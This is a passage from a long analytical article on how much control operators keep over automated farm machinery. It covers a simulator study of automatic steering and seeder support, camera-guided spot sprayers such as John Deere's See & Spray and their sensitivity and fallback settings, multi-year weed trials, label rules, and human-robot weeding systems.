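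The types of error suggest a possible explanation. Drivers missed a fault or acted at the wrong time in 62 cases, adjusted in the wrong direction in 58, and chose the wrong parameter in only 6. A flashing box shows which parameter needs attention, which drivers seldom got wrong, but not whether its value is too high or too low. A driver who finds the fault unaided has to read the value first and so probably knows the direction before adjusting it, while a driver who reacts to a flashing box can skip that step. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the results for suggested actions. These named the direction, yet wrong-direction errors were not significantly rarer than without support.

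Haste is another possible cause of the errors, but the evidence for it is poor. Drivers made the most errors and reacted most slowly with highlighting. Across the experiment, longer reaction times correlated with more errors (0.48).

The figures for full automation do not measure human override, because the computer corrected each fault and left the driver nothing to override. The 0.66 seconds is the delay of the simulator's computer and circuit boards, which Bashiri and Mann had expected to be close to zero. The one recorded error was presumably an unnecessary adjustment. A test of override at this level would require the simulator to make a wrong adjustment and record whether the driver reversed it.

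The counts also do not give a failure rate, because the paper does not report how many faults each driver faced. An average of one error in 12 minutes would be alarming if each driver faced three faults, but much less so if each faced thirty.

### The effect of automatic steering

Students with automatic steering made 50 errors in total, and those who steered by hand made 76. The difference was not significant (p = 0.2), but with 15 drivers in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Excluding full automation, mean reaction times were 1.71 seconds with automatic steering and 1.96 by hand, which was also not a significant difference. The paper also gives averages of 0.67 and 1.01 seconds for all five levels together, but these are best ignored because they do not fit the means for the separate levels, which average about 1.6 seconds.

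Most of the gap in errors came from a single level of support. When the display showed a diagnosis, drivers averaged 0.47 errors under automatic steering and 1.8 when steering by hand, for totals of 7 and 27. At the other four levels combined, the totals were 43 and 49. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of support depended on whether steering was automatic or manual. A likely reason is that drivers who steer by hand have little time to read a message and work out a response. If so, suggested actions should have helped them by giving them the response, and the gap in errors was smaller at that level.

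Automatic steering significantly reduced one kind of error, missed faults and adjustments at the wrong time. This is good evidence for the usual argument that automatic steering frees the driver to watch the implement. However, the experiment did not measure what the driver stopped watching in exchange, and none of the tasks it scored involved a bystander or a parked pickup.

### Situation awareness and what the press made of it

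Situation awareness, as usually defined by the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses this definition and notes that people detect hazards later when they lose awareness at any level. Farmers in a British survey, described in the University of Aberdeen's *Situation awareness in tractors*, said they had to keep track of the cab's systems, the implement, the surroundings and their own condition, and that blind spots and fatigue made this harder.

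The Manitoba team also measured awareness in its thirty drivers. According to the abstract of Bashiri's doctoral thesis, *Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness* (2015), awareness rose with the level of support for the seeder, but fell to about its no-support level when the computer took over the whole task. Automatic steering reduced the demand on the driver's attention but did not change the other two components of awareness.

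The abstract adds that this component "had negative effect on overall situation awareness", which is easy to misread as a harmful effect of automatic steering. The components appear to be those of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that calculates awareness as

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention).

Demand counts against awareness in this formula. If automatic steering lowers demand and leaves the rest unchanged, the score rises.

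Press accounts have been simpler than the thesis. In a student newspaper profile, The Manitoban's *Simulating the automated experience* (2014), Bashiri said that awareness decreased as his team increased automation support. The headline of a notice from the Canadian Centre for Health and Safety in Agriculture's *Farm safety* said that too much automation can reduce awareness and contribute to more injuries. Both accounts match the thesis on the last step, from a suggested action to full automation, but not on the earlier steps, where awareness rose. "Too much" is a fair summary if it means taking the driver out of the task entirely. The claim about injuries goes beyond the simulator results, which cover reaction times, errors, awareness and workload.

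Higher awareness scores also did not always come with fewer errors. With no support, awareness was low, but drivers made 19 errors, the fewest at any level where they corrected the faults themselves. With suggested actions, awareness was higher, but drivers made 33 errors. If drivers rated their own awareness, as SART requires, they may have been reporting how well informed they felt. A helpful display can increase that feeling even in a driver who then adjusts a value in the wrong direction. A manufacturer that tested a new display only by asking drivers how aware they were would have missed the extra errors.

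### Workload

After each block, the students rated their mental workload on a questionnaire about attention, visual demand, stress, time pressure and interference between tasks. Bashiri and Mann first presented this part of the work in *Drivers' Mental Workload In Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013). According to Bashiri's thesis, workload was moderate while the driver helped control the seeder, and full automation reduced the average by 18%. Students who reported a higher workload tended to react more slowly (a correlation of 0.52) and make more errors (0.32).

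Heart-rate measurements were less consistent. Bashiri and Mann (2014), in *Heart Rate Variability in Response to Task Automation in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated 15 measures from the intervals between heartbeats, which usually vary less when a person makes a mental effort. Only five changed with the level of support, and some of those contradicted the others. None differed significantly between manual and automatic steering. The best-known measure, the variation at around 0.1 Hz, differed between full automation and the four levels at which the driver still had something to do, but not among those four.

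A presence check could in principle be improved by monitoring the driver's pulse to detect when she had stopped paying attention. Based on these results, such a monitor might detect that she had nothing to do, but it would not reliably distinguish a busy driver from a less busy one.

### How far the results apply to a working farm

Bashiri and Mann acknowledge that the students were experienced tractor drivers but not skilled operators of air seeders. An operator who has run the same seeder for ten seasons might hear a blockage before the display shows it, or might no longer look at the display. The students had 15 minutes to learn the system. Some chose a morning session and others an afternoon one, which may have added to the differences between them.

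The 12-minute blocks also ended before the problem Bainbridge described would normally appear, since the vigilance studies she relied on found that attention failed after about half an hour. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, a study of car drivers, found that watching the road for hazards during automated driving led to the same decline in performance as traditional vigilance tasks, and it predicts that errors will increase with time on task. The Manitoba reaction times are probably close to the best a driver can do, because the students were fresh, knew that faults would come and had little else to look at.

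The most serious gap is that the experiment did not test how drivers react when the steering itself goes wrong. All the faults were in the seeder, so the results show only how automatic steering affects a driver's attention to other equipment. The support for the seeder also seems to have worked throughout, since the papers describe no false alarms, missing alarms or wrong suggestions. The experiment therefore could not detect complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability justifies. Complacency becomes visible only when the system makes a mistake that the driver should have caught.

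Bashiri told The Manitoban about a kind of failure that he could not stage. He said that drivers had fallen asleep at the wheel, and that one tractor "was drowned" after it missed its path at a headland, where the driver should have taken over the steering. He gave no date or place. The story is consistent with the weakness of seat switches, but one anecdote cannot show how often such failures happen.

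### Long days and lower stress

Later research has moved outside the laboratory but has mostly measured how drivers feel. In *An Automated On-The-Go Unloading System Reduces Harvest Operator Stress*, Burgers, Kamarei and colleagues (2024) studied real harvests in the United States. During on-the-go unloading, a moving combine empties its grain into a cart that a tractor pulls alongside. Raven's system steers the tractor and matches its speed to the combine's. The operators wore wristbands that measured the electrical conductance of their skin, and the team counted brief rises as stressful events.

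The nine grain-cart drivers had 4.35 such events a minute with the system and 5.64 without it. The average reduction within each driver was 18%, although one driver's stress rose by 11%. For six combine operators the reduction was 12% and not significant. All four authors work for CNH, Raven's parent company. The analysis excluded 15 of the 28 operators who enrolled, six of them because a software bug kept the system from running at their site. The study was about stress, so it did not cover how operators dealt with that bug, which would have been useful to know.

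Its records of working hours are more useful for judging the Manitoba experiment. The team logged three tractors over 61 workdays during peak harvest. The tractor was in use for more than 9 hours on 47 days, more than 12 hours on 32, and more than 17 hours on two. These hours include pauses, and two operators shared one of the tractors, so an operator's day could be shorter than the tractor's. Still, a 12-hour day is sixty times as long as one block of the Manitoba experiment.

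*Vision and Radar Steering Reduces Agricultural Sprayer Operator Stress* (Burgers and Vanderwerff, 2022) had earlier reported a larger effect on sprayers. Four professional operators drove 51 passes, some by hand and some with a Raven system that steers by camera and radar. Their rate of stressful events was 48% lower with the system, and steering was about as accurate as by hand.

Lower stress may well benefit operators who work such hours, and a less tired driver should be better at taking over. But a driver may also be calm because she has stopped paying attention. Skin conductance cannot distinguish a calm, attentive driver from an inattentive one, and neither study tested whether the relaxed drivers would notice a fault.

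### Where drivers look

Eye tracking could help distinguish calm attention from inattention, but there is little eye-tracking data for tractors. John Deere reports that drivers spent 13% less time looking forward with AutoTrac Vision. This average doesn't show how long each glance away lasted, so it can't establish whether drivers still looked up often enough to see an obstacle.

Szabó, Hushki and colleagues (2017), in *Operator's behaviour measuring methodology inside off-road vehicle cabin, operator's focusing scheme*, tried out eye-tracking glasses on one operator in a CLAAS tractor parked in a laboratory. While somebody explained the controls to him during a recording of almost nine minutes, he looked at the front dashboard for 100 seconds and at the side panel for 34. The trial shows only that the glasses work in a cab. The team also planned to follow five operators through six hours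 of field work, which would have shown how attention changes over a long shift.

Cameras in the cab can supply some of the missing context. *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021) describes sessions in which researchers watched a worker cultivate with satellite steering and a camera-guided cultivator, and asked what was left for him to do. They needed one view of the worker, one through the windscreen of the row ends and obstacles, and one to the rear to see whether the cultivator was working properly. Drivers have to divide their attention between the same front and rear views.

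### Takeover after a steering failure

No experiment published through 2026 appears to measure how a tractor driver in the cab takes over after automatic steering fails, or to follow drivers' errors through a full working day. Mann's group has turned to studying people who supervise machines remotely. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, found that participants preferred warnings they could see and feel to warnings they could see and hear. This preference is a reasonable starting point for designing an alarm, but it is weak evidence of how fast or how well someone in a cab would act on one.

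Research on cars is much further along. *When Context Dominates* (2026) examines how ready drivers are to take over under different hazards and mental loads. In this field, the car typically alerts the driver to intervene, much as a tractor does when its automatic steering disengages because it has lost its satellite signal. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied what they call a "silent failure", the harder case in which automated lane keeping fails without an alert and the driver has to notice for herself. Faulty satellite corrections, like those of May 2024, can cause the same kind of failure in a tractor.

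Bashiri and Mann warn that results from cars do not transfer directly to tractors. A tractor moves more slowly, and an error of half a metre usually spoils a row without endangering anyone. But a car driver can see from the lane markings that she is drifting, whereas a tractor driver without row markers may have only the display to go by, and it uses the same faulty position as the steering.

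## Camera-guided spot sprayers

Weeds tend to grow in patches, so a spot sprayer can save much of the herbicide that a broadcast sprayer would apply to weed-free ground. The operator exercises authority mostly by choosing the settings before spraying, and may not learn for days or even years whether they were good choices.

### One weed, from image to spray

When a John Deere See & Spray passes over a pigweed seedling 2 cm tall between two rows of soybeans, a camera on its boom photographs the seedling together with the soil and the crop. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. For every pixel, the software estimates the probability that it shows a weed, a crop plant or neither, and it counts the pixel as weed if the weed probability exceeds a threshold. It then locates the weed and opens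 each nozzle whose droplets could reach it, given the type of tip and its position at that moment.

The 2021 See & Spray Select has a simpler task because it works only on ground without a crop. It treats any green spot of about 6 mm or more as a weed. According to Wolf at Sprayers101, an initial calibration links the parts of the image to the nozzles so that the processor can select which one to open.

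With the nozzles pointing straight down, the Select's 1.5 m view and top speed of 12 mph (5.36 m per second) leave the machine

1.5 m ÷ 5.36 m/s = 0.28 s

to process the image, choose the nozzles, open the valves and get the droplets to the ground. On later See & Spray models, the imaging takes 30 milliseconds, according to Miller, in *Sense and Act Tech for Precision Spray*. The sprayer moves 16 cm in that time. A small robot sprayer that Rasool, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying*, built from cheap components kept the delay from detection to nozzle under 250 milliseconds, which would barely fit.

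Drivers in the Manitoba simulator took 1.46 seconds on average to respond, even when the display told them what to do. At 12 mph, the camera would have to detect weeds almost 8 m ahead to give a person that long to veto a shot. Even with a longer view, the operator would have to judge some 145 weeds a second, because Deere treats 3,000 weeds an acre as typical for fallow ground and a 120-foot boom at that speed covers an acre in about 21 seconds. On some research sprayers, a person marks or confirms individual targets, but an operator could not keep up at this rate.

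Fitting an adaptor that tilts the nozzles 40 degrees backwards makes the Select more productive by raising its speed limit to 16 mph. If the spray flew in a straight line from a boom 66 cm high, it would land about 55 cm further back. The machine would then have roughly 2.05 m in which to respond, or 0.29 seconds at 16 mph, so the software would have no more time than it does without the tilt.

### Settings in place of a veto

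The operator of the Select sets the sensitivity and also chooses between two nozzle modes. In single-nozzle mode, the system opens one nozzle if the weed is directly below it and two if the weed is between them. In overlapping mode, it opens three to six. Deere intended overlapping mode for herbicides such as dicamba, whose labels require nozzles that cover the ground properly only when their spray patterns overlap.

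Spraying a longer patch around each plant makes a hit more likely when the boom bounces or the sprayer travels fast, but it uses more herbicide. John Deere advertises average savings of 77% with the Select, but according to the small print, this figure applies to small and medium spray lengths. An operator who chooses the longest patch will probably save less.

Newer models can also vary the dose with the amount of green growth. *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (Miller, 2026) quotes an example from Josh Ladd, a marketing manager at Deere. The operator sets markers at 40% and 90% biomass and a range of 10 to 20 gallons an acre, and the sprayer adjusts the rate between them. Below 40%, the operator may turn the spray off because the crop there isn't worth more money, or apply the maximum to help it catch up. Only the operator can decide which aim to pursue, because the same biomass reading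 can justify either action.

The operator can't change some limits. John Deere's *See & Spray Gen 2* lists wheat and barley as crops in which the system targets broadleaf weeds only, so the operator can't make it spot-spray grasses there. Targeted passes in a crop require a renewable software licence, though passes on fallow land do not. The number of tanks on the sprayer also restricts the operator. Residual herbicides stay in the soil and stop later weeds from emerging, but only where they land. With a single tank, the operator must either spot-spray them along with everything else or make a separate broadcast pass.

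Avent and colleagues warn that software updates may alter the threshold behind each sensitivity level, even if the operator leaves the setting alone. An operator who has relied on level 3 for two seasons may therefore get a different balance of errors in the third season. This is a milder version of the problem with the dryer setpoint that changes between morning and noon.

### What the sprayer does when it cannot aim

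The Select switches to what Deere calls Fallback Mode when it can no longer aim properly. According to Sprayers101, this happens if the boom leaves its permitted height of 66 to 120 cm, a nozzle exceeds the speed limit, or the light, a sensor or a processor has a fault. At the wrong height, the calibration between image and nozzles no longer matches the ground. Above the speed limit, the nozzle may have passed the weed before the valve opens.

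When the boom moves out of its range, it either shuts off or broadcasts through the spot-spraying nozzles, depending on what the operator chose beforehand. The operator would usually have no time to decide in the moment, since a boom may bounce out of range and back within a second or two.

In an example with invented numbers, a sprayer works a 100-hectare field where spot spraying normally covers 30% of the ground. It runs in fallback on 10 hectares and sprays 27 of the other 90.

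- With broadcast fallback, it also sprays the remaining 10 hectares. The total rises to 37, and the farmer uses almost a quarter more herbicide than he would without any fallback.
- With shut-off, the total is 27 hectares, and a tenth of the field gets no herbicide at all. If the cameras normally miss 5% of the weeds and the weeds are evenly spread, the share that escapes rises from 5% to 14.5%.

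Broadcast spraying is the safer choice against weeds that set a lot of seed. Shut-off makes sense if the herbicide is expensive, the field has few weeds, or the operator can easily come back. The Select's display maps the ground where it applied no herbicide, which helps the operator return to missed strips if they can tell which ones were skipped because a camera failed rather than because there were no weeds.

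Operators try to avoid fallback by driving one or two miles an hour below the 12 mph limit, because the limit applies to each nozzle and the outer end of the boom moves faster than the cab in a curve. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, the outer tip of a 120-foot boom travels 18% faster than the cab. At 11 mph the tip reaches 13 mph, which triggers fallback, while at 10 mph it stays just below 12. The boom also swings backwards and forwards on its mounting, which briefly increases nozzle speed. Slowing from 12 to 10 mph makes the job take a fifth longer.

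Deere has since reduced one cause of bad images, dust, by moving the four centre cameras on its model year 2027 sprayers from behind the wheels to in front of them. John Deere's *See & Spray Premium Precision Upgrade* says the new position also improves savings, which suggests that dust had been causing unnecessary spraying. *Taking Computer Vision Products from Prototype to Robust Product* (Jamtgaard and Padwick, 2025) shows that Blue River, the Deere subsidiary behind See & Spray, also has software that predicts image quality in real time and covers dust, fog, condensation, low light and blur.

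Fallback works only for problems that the machine can measure, so it does not catch a sharp image that the software misreads. Kody Came, who farms in Kansas, told Miller that in his family's first year with See & Spray, it could not tell velvetleaf from soybeans and so did not spray the velvetleaf. By the second year, an updated model could tell them apart. In the first year, the boom was level, the speed was right and the cameras presumably worked, so nothing would have triggered fallback, and the Cames had to notice the surviving weeds themselves.

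### A low dose everywhere

Very small weeds, and those under crop residue, may not appear in the image. Operators can guard against this by spraying the whole field at a reduced dose and adding the full dose where the cameras detect something. WEEDit, a competing system, calls this Combined Mode. Deere's system uses two nozzles at each position, one for the broadcast spray and one for the spots. In Wolf's example, the broadcast rate is 5 gallons an acre and the spot rate is 15.

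The precaution uses up much of the saving. If 30% of the field gets the full dose and the rest gets 30% of that dose, the farmer uses 51% of the herbicide needed for a full broadcast, compared with 30% for pure spot spraying. Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on which weeds the cameras miss. The reduced dose is enough to kill the smallest ones, but a larger weed hidden under straw may survive it. Avent and colleagues list low-dose exposure among the factors that could speed up the evolution of herbicide resistance.

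### Missed weeds and false detections

Engineers describe the trade between missed weeds and false detections with two ratios, which Rasool and colleagues define in the standard way:

recall = weeds detected ÷ (weeds detected + weeds missed)

precision = weeds detected ÷ (weeds detected + false detections)

A sprayer that keeps every nozzle open has perfect recall but very low precision, so a spot sprayer has to be judged on both. In indoor tests with 15 potted hibiscus plants, Rasool and colleagues' robot scored 0.99 for precision and nearly 1 for recall. Both scores fell to little more than 0.5 when it had to outline the plants rather than just find them. Results from potted plants are weak evidence of performance in a soybean field, where leaves overlap and weeds vary in size.

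In Deere's 2022 software, the highest sensitivity level corresponded to a confidence threshold of 0.4, medium to 0.7 and the lowest to 0.9. At the lowest level, a nozzle opened only when detection confidence was very high, so the operator got few false detections but many missed weeds. With the threshold at zero, the machine sprayed everything.

Avent and colleagues measured how often the sprayer missed weeds in eleven experiments in corn, cotton and soybeans across five American states in 2022. They marked individual weeds with wooden stakes, recorded their size, and added blue dye to the herbicide. After each pass they checked which weeds had turned blue. The analysis covers 7,164 weeds. The table shows the estimated share that the sprayer hit, for weeds of median size in each group.

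| Weed group | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity | Median height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning glories | 99.6% | 84.4% | 3.8 cm |
| Grasses | 99.1% | 70.3% | 3.2 cm |
| Low, spreading broadleaf weeds | 99.1% | 68.8% | 1.3 cm |
| Mallow family | 98.9% | 62.9% | 1.3 cm |
| Yellow nutsedge | 98.5% | 55.8% | 7.6 cm |
| Pigweeds | 98.0% | 48.3% | 1.9 cm |

The groups are not directly comparable because larger weeds are easier to detect. Pigweeds come last partly because they were small. According to a fact sheet from the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service, the sprayer missed yellow nutsedge most often. The table also shows poor results for nutsedge, although it was the tallest weed.

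At the highest sensitivity, the sprayer hit at least 98% of every weed group, which is close to broadcast spraying. At the lowest, it missed about half of the small pigweeds, a group that includes Palmer amaranth, which has become resistant to many herbicides. Some hits were accidental, since a nozzle that opens for a large weed can wet an undetected neighbour. Three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River, which built the test sprayer, so the study is not fully independent, although its low-sensitivity results are unfavourable to the product.

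### Three years on the same plots

Missed weeds do harm through the seed they leave, so a single pass can't show their effect. In *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) followed the same soybean plots at Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024. All the plots got a broadcast herbicide at planting. After the crop emerged, the team used a small version of See & Spray, travelling at 12 mph, to spray each plot twice more by broadcast, spot spraying at the highest sensitivity or spot spraying at the lowest. Each treatment had six plots. The team estimated the seed in the soil by taking samples at the start and end of the study and counting the seedlings that came up in a greenhouse.

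| | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first pass after emergence | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second pass | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Rise in Palmer amaranth seedlings from soil samples, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |

At the lowest sensitivity, weed density before spraying rose from 867 plants a hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. It did not rise with broadcast spraying or at the highest sensitivity. According to the abstract, the soil's stock of seed did not increase under these two treatments either. The greenhouse counts went up for all three treatments, so the increases for these two were presumably not statistically significant.

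Choosing the lowest setting saves the farmer little spraying. It reduced the sprayed area by about 17 percentage points on the first pass but hardly at all on the second, probably because more weeds were left to spray by then. Over both passes, the lowest setting sprayed about a sixth less than the highest but left four times as many Palmer amaranth plants at harvest.

The benefits of setting the sensitivity too low appear before the harm. The farmer sees a smaller herbicide bill in the same month. Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology* also reports about 4 bushels an acre more soybeans at the low setting, likely because the herbicide injured the crop less. The extra weeds appear a year later, when they could just as well be the result of a wet spring. A second pass did not repair the damage, because pigweeds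 that survived the first had become too hard to kill. The operator therefore has full authority over the sensitivity, but he learns the effects of his choice too late to use that authority well unless he walks the field within a few days of spraying.

Spot spraying saved an average of $43 to $129 a hectare, or 19% to 57% of the $227 cost of broadcast spraying for the two passes. These savings account for the more expensive machine and Deere's fee, put at $12.36 for every hectare left unsprayed. The trial covers one site and one crop, and Deere updated the detection software between seasons. Wind also blew chaff between plots at harvest, which would tend to make the treatments look more alike than they were. Still, the trial is the best evidence so far on the effects of a sensitivity setting over several years.

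Other trials also suggest that spot spraying can match broadcast spraying when the operator sets the detection level high. Avent and colleagues cite a Nebraska study by Leise and colleagues (2025) in which See & Spray, at its highest detection level, controlled 92% of the waterhemp in soybeans, compared with 91% for broadcast. In corn, the rival Greeneye system controlled at least 90% of the Palmer amaranth.

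Results from ordinary farms are less systematic. Sprayers101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario* follows Todd Frey, a contractor who sprayed his own 125-acre corn field in 2025 at medium sensitivity and medium patch size. The machine sprayed 25.8% of the field, and by his prices the job cost C$3,508 instead of C$4,139, despite a higher dose. The article gives no count of surviving weeds, but it does show why deciding whether to spot-spray is hard. Cameras found far more weeds than a person could see on foot, and a few customers paid the premium for fields that turned out to need a broadcast.

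### Hitting the weed properly

In the dye tests, a weed counts as treated if any blue reaches it, but it may still survive. In *Targeted herbicide spraying systems*, Ugljic, Mobli and colleagues (2026) studied whether sprayed weeds survive, without using a camera. They pushed a small boom on a bicycle wheel over weeds in Wisconsin soybeans and compared one nozzle with three, at boom heights of 53 and 76 cm. They sprayed glufosinate, which kills only the tissue it touches.

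Spraying with three nozzles controlled 92% of common ragweed, compared with 78% for one nozzle. For giant ragweed, the figures were 96% and 88%. Raising the boom reduced control of giant ragweed from 95% to 88%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The higher position is realistic, because John Deere advertises that its boom control keeps the tip within 10 inches of the target height 95% of the time, and the experiment raised the boom by slightly less than 10 inches.

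Wind mattered even more. With a fan blowing at 10 km/h across the boom in a shed, the spray from three nozzles covered 29% of a test card, compared with 58% without the fan. In a second test, vertical nozzles and nozzles tilted 30 degrees backwards did equally well in still air, but in wind the vertical ones covered 22% and the tilted ones 16%. The tilt does allow higher speeds. Miller reports that Deere's newest model has a limit of 16 mph, but only 12 mph with vertical nozzles, so an operator who wants better coverage in wind has to drive more slowly.

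These results favour opening several nozzles, though partly because three nozzles deliver more liquid than one. Too much overlap can also raise the dose above the label's limit. The operator has to match the nozzle type, nozzle spacing and boom height, which the cameras do not check.

### The newest See & Spray and its rivals

Deere announced See & Spray Gen 2 in January 2026 for model year 2027. It replaces the Select, Premium and Ultimate versions on new sprayers and adds wheat, barley, canola, peanuts and sugar beets to corn, soybeans and cotton. Deere's current list also includes sorghum and edible beans. John Deere (2026) offers lights along the whole boom, but only for night work on fallow ground. Miller reports that the new cameras can identify nearly four times as many weeds, down to a quarter of an inch across. Ladd told him that the old system had not been missing weeds, which is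 hard to reconcile with that figure. The Arkansas results describe Gen 2's predecessors, and no independent trial of Gen 2 itself seems to have appeared yet.

| System | Cameras | What the operator sets | Saving the maker claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| See & Spray (John Deere) | Mostly along the boom | Sensitivity, patch size, dose | 59% on average in 2024 |
| SenseApply and IntelliSense (CNH) | One on the cab | Maximum, minimum and "safe" rate | Up to 60%, on weeds in bare ground |
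| Greeneye | Along the boom | One nozzle per weed, or its neighbours too | 87% of the spot-sprayed herbicide |
| SymphonyVision Spot (Precision Planting) | Every 5 feet along the boom | A rate for each of four levels of weed severity | 55% on one 63-acre field |

The savings are not comparable because they come from different fields and herbicides. The CNH figure is from New Holland's *Sprayer Automation & Sensing*.

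CNH's camera covers the ground 50 feet ahead, and the sprayer can travel at up to 25 mph, according to Farmers Hot Line's *Precision Tech Gets Smarter* (2025). At that speed it reaches the edge of the view in 1.4 seconds, which is five times what the Select allows but slightly less than the Manitoba drivers needed for a single fault. CNH also gives the operator a choice between Deere's two extremes. He sets a "safe" rate at the start of the job, which appears to be a fallback for when low sun or low speed keeps the camera from working well. He can change the rate from the cab if he disagrees with the system. Another mode sprays a base rate everywhere and increases it where the camera detects more weeds.

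Precision Planting's *Our Vision Your Sprayer* describes a similar approach. The operator sets a rate for each level of weed severity (none, low, medium and high), which is based on the size and density of the weeds. In the version that sprays continuously, the rate he chooses for "none" depends on how much he trusts the cameras.

Operators who can fall back on broadcast spraying may choose not to. CNH's product manager told Farmers Hot Line about a tester in eastern Washington who had used the system for two or three months when a faulty update crashed it, in ideal weather and at a critical time for spraying. The sprayer could still broadcast, but the tester parked it and waited a day and a half for a repair. The manager presents this as proof of how much users value the product, and it may be, but it also shows how quickly a farmer can stop seeing the manual method as worth using.

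### What orchard sensors cannot judge

Growers have been fitting sensors to orchard sprayers, which use a fan to blow droplets into trees, for much longer. The citrus grower Bert Roper and his son sold their first ultrasonic system in 1984. It opened the nozzles only where it detected a tree. In the family's groves, it used 10 gallons an acre instead of the usual 250. Newer sensors also adjust the flow to the density of the leaves.

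Sprayers101's *Optics on Airblast Sprayers* explains that these sensors do not measure whether the droplets reach the tree, land on the leaves and stay there. That depends on droplet size, weather and the strength and direction of the air from the fan, which the operator has to set. The operator also has to hang water-sensitive paper in the canopy to see where the spray lands, and repeat the check as the leaves grow. Some specialists would never let the sensors close the top nozzles, because treetops are hard to reach with spray.

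Field sprayers have the same gap, because a See & Spray map records which nozzles opened but not which weeds the spray hit. The Arkansas researchers had to use blue dye to find out, and a farmer could do much the same on a small strip to check how well his settings work.

### Label, wind and buffer zones

US federal law prohibits using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label, and Canada has a similar rule. The label states the permitted crops and the maximum dose. It often also limits wind speed, droplet size and boom height, and requires unsprayed buffer zones next to water or sensitive plants. The label applies whether a person or a camera opens the nozzle. John Deere's *See & Spray Ultimate* notes that targeted spraying follows the label's instructions for broadcast spraying. Operators of spray drones must follow the label as well as additional rules specific to drones.

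Most labels predate spot spraying, so applicators can be unsure how to apply them. In Ontario, an operator might mix the herbicide stronger than usual and argue that he stays within the limit per hectare because he sprays only part of each hectare. If he doubles the concentration and sprays 30% of the field, he uses 60% of the maximum dose averaged over the field, but every sprayed spot receives 200%, which can leave too much residue for the next crop. If the sprayer then goes into broadcast fallback, it applies the double dose to a whole strip. An operator using a strong mix should therefore set fallback to shut-off. A few Canadian labels prevent the problem by also fixing the ratio of product to water.

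The American statute generally lets an applicator use less than the label dose unless the label forbids it, so the operator usually has to judge whether a legal but reduced broadcast could encourage resistance. Australian labels give more guidance on which method to use. They specify whether a stronger mix is allowed for spot spraying, and most require a conventional broadcast where weeds cover more than 30% of the field. The operator has to estimate weed cover before starting, and Frey's season suggests that estimates made on foot will often be too low.

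The operator also has to judge wind and drift. The fallback settings offer little protection because they are designed to keep the spray on target, not to stop it drifting onto neighbouring property. A Select will keep spot spraying with its boom at 115 cm, which is within its permitted range, although halving the boom height roughly halves the potential for drift. Nozzles that produce large droplets reduce drift, but Deere's kit for older sprayers can't reach its top speed of 15 mph with two of the company's low-drift types, which gives an operator in a hurry a reason to choose other nozzles.

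The camera cannot distinguish a weed in a buffer zone from any other weed, so the operator has to keep the boom out of the zone or mark its boundary on the display before he starts. On calm, clear nights, cool air often settles near the ground under warmer air, and fine droplets can hang in it and drift a long way. Many labels forbid spraying in these conditions, so an operator using a lit boom at night has to check for them himself. The 2021 Select needed daylight, which kept its operators out of the field for most of those hours.

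## Research sprayers in which a person marks or confirms the target

A See & Spray opens its nozzles within a fraction of a second, so nobody can judge its targets one by one. Researchers in Israel, Germany and Cyprus have built and tested systems in which a robot photographs the crop and a person decides whether it should treat each weed or bunch of grapes. The time available for these decisions depends on how much labor the farm is willing to pay for.

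Researchers first involved a person because the detectors were poor. Bechar and Edan (2003), in *Human‐robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, explain that harvesting robots missed many targets and raised many false alarms because fields and the objects in them vary. On images taken in the field, a person and a robot working together detected more targets in less time, although looking more carefully normally takes longer. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration in Target Recognition*, add that a human operator can also make the robot itself simpler.

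### Four ways to divide the decision

Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006), in *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems*, tested four levels of collaboration, from fully manual to fully autonomous:

1. The person marks every target in the image without help.
2. The software highlights likely targets. The person approves the correct ones and marks any that the software missed.
3. The software marks the targets. The person cancels the false ones and adds any that are missing.
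4. The software marks the targets and nobody checks them.

The operator may see the same picture with the same boxes at levels 2 and 3, but if she ignores a box, the robot leaves that object alone at level 2 and treats it at level 3. If she is called away for ten minutes, the robot therefore misses targets at level 2 and treats false detections at level 3. A designer who writes only that "the operator reviews the detections" omits the most important fact about her authority, which is what the robot does when she doesn't respond.

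Another arrangement, between levels 3 and 4, refers only some targets to a person. ICT-AGRI-FOOD's *«SAVSAR»*, a project description from a European network of research funders, includes a mixed mode in which a vineyard sprayer works by itself until it meets a situation that needs human intervention. This saves most of the operator's time, but a person or the system has to recognise when intervention is needed.

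### Weeding carrots from a desk

The German project RemoteFarming.1 planned to move through these arrangements in order. Its robot, BoniRob, crushes weeds instead of spraying them, but the person's task is the same as on a sprayer. Sellmann, Bangert and colleagues (2014), in *RemoteFarming.1*, chose organic carrots because the plants stand about 2.5 cm apart and no existing machine could weed between them plant by plant.

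BoniRob drives itself along the ridge and photographs the plants in a shaded space under its body, once in red light and once in infrared. The software merges the two pictures into an image in which plants stand out clearly from soil, and sends it over a mobile network to a worker, who marks the weeds on a web page. A second camera shows the plants from the side, which helps the worker check her decision where leaves overlap. A robotic arm then moves to each marked position, and a tube holds the weed down while a stamp pushes it into the soil. BoniRob takes the next image only after it has stamped all the marked weeds.

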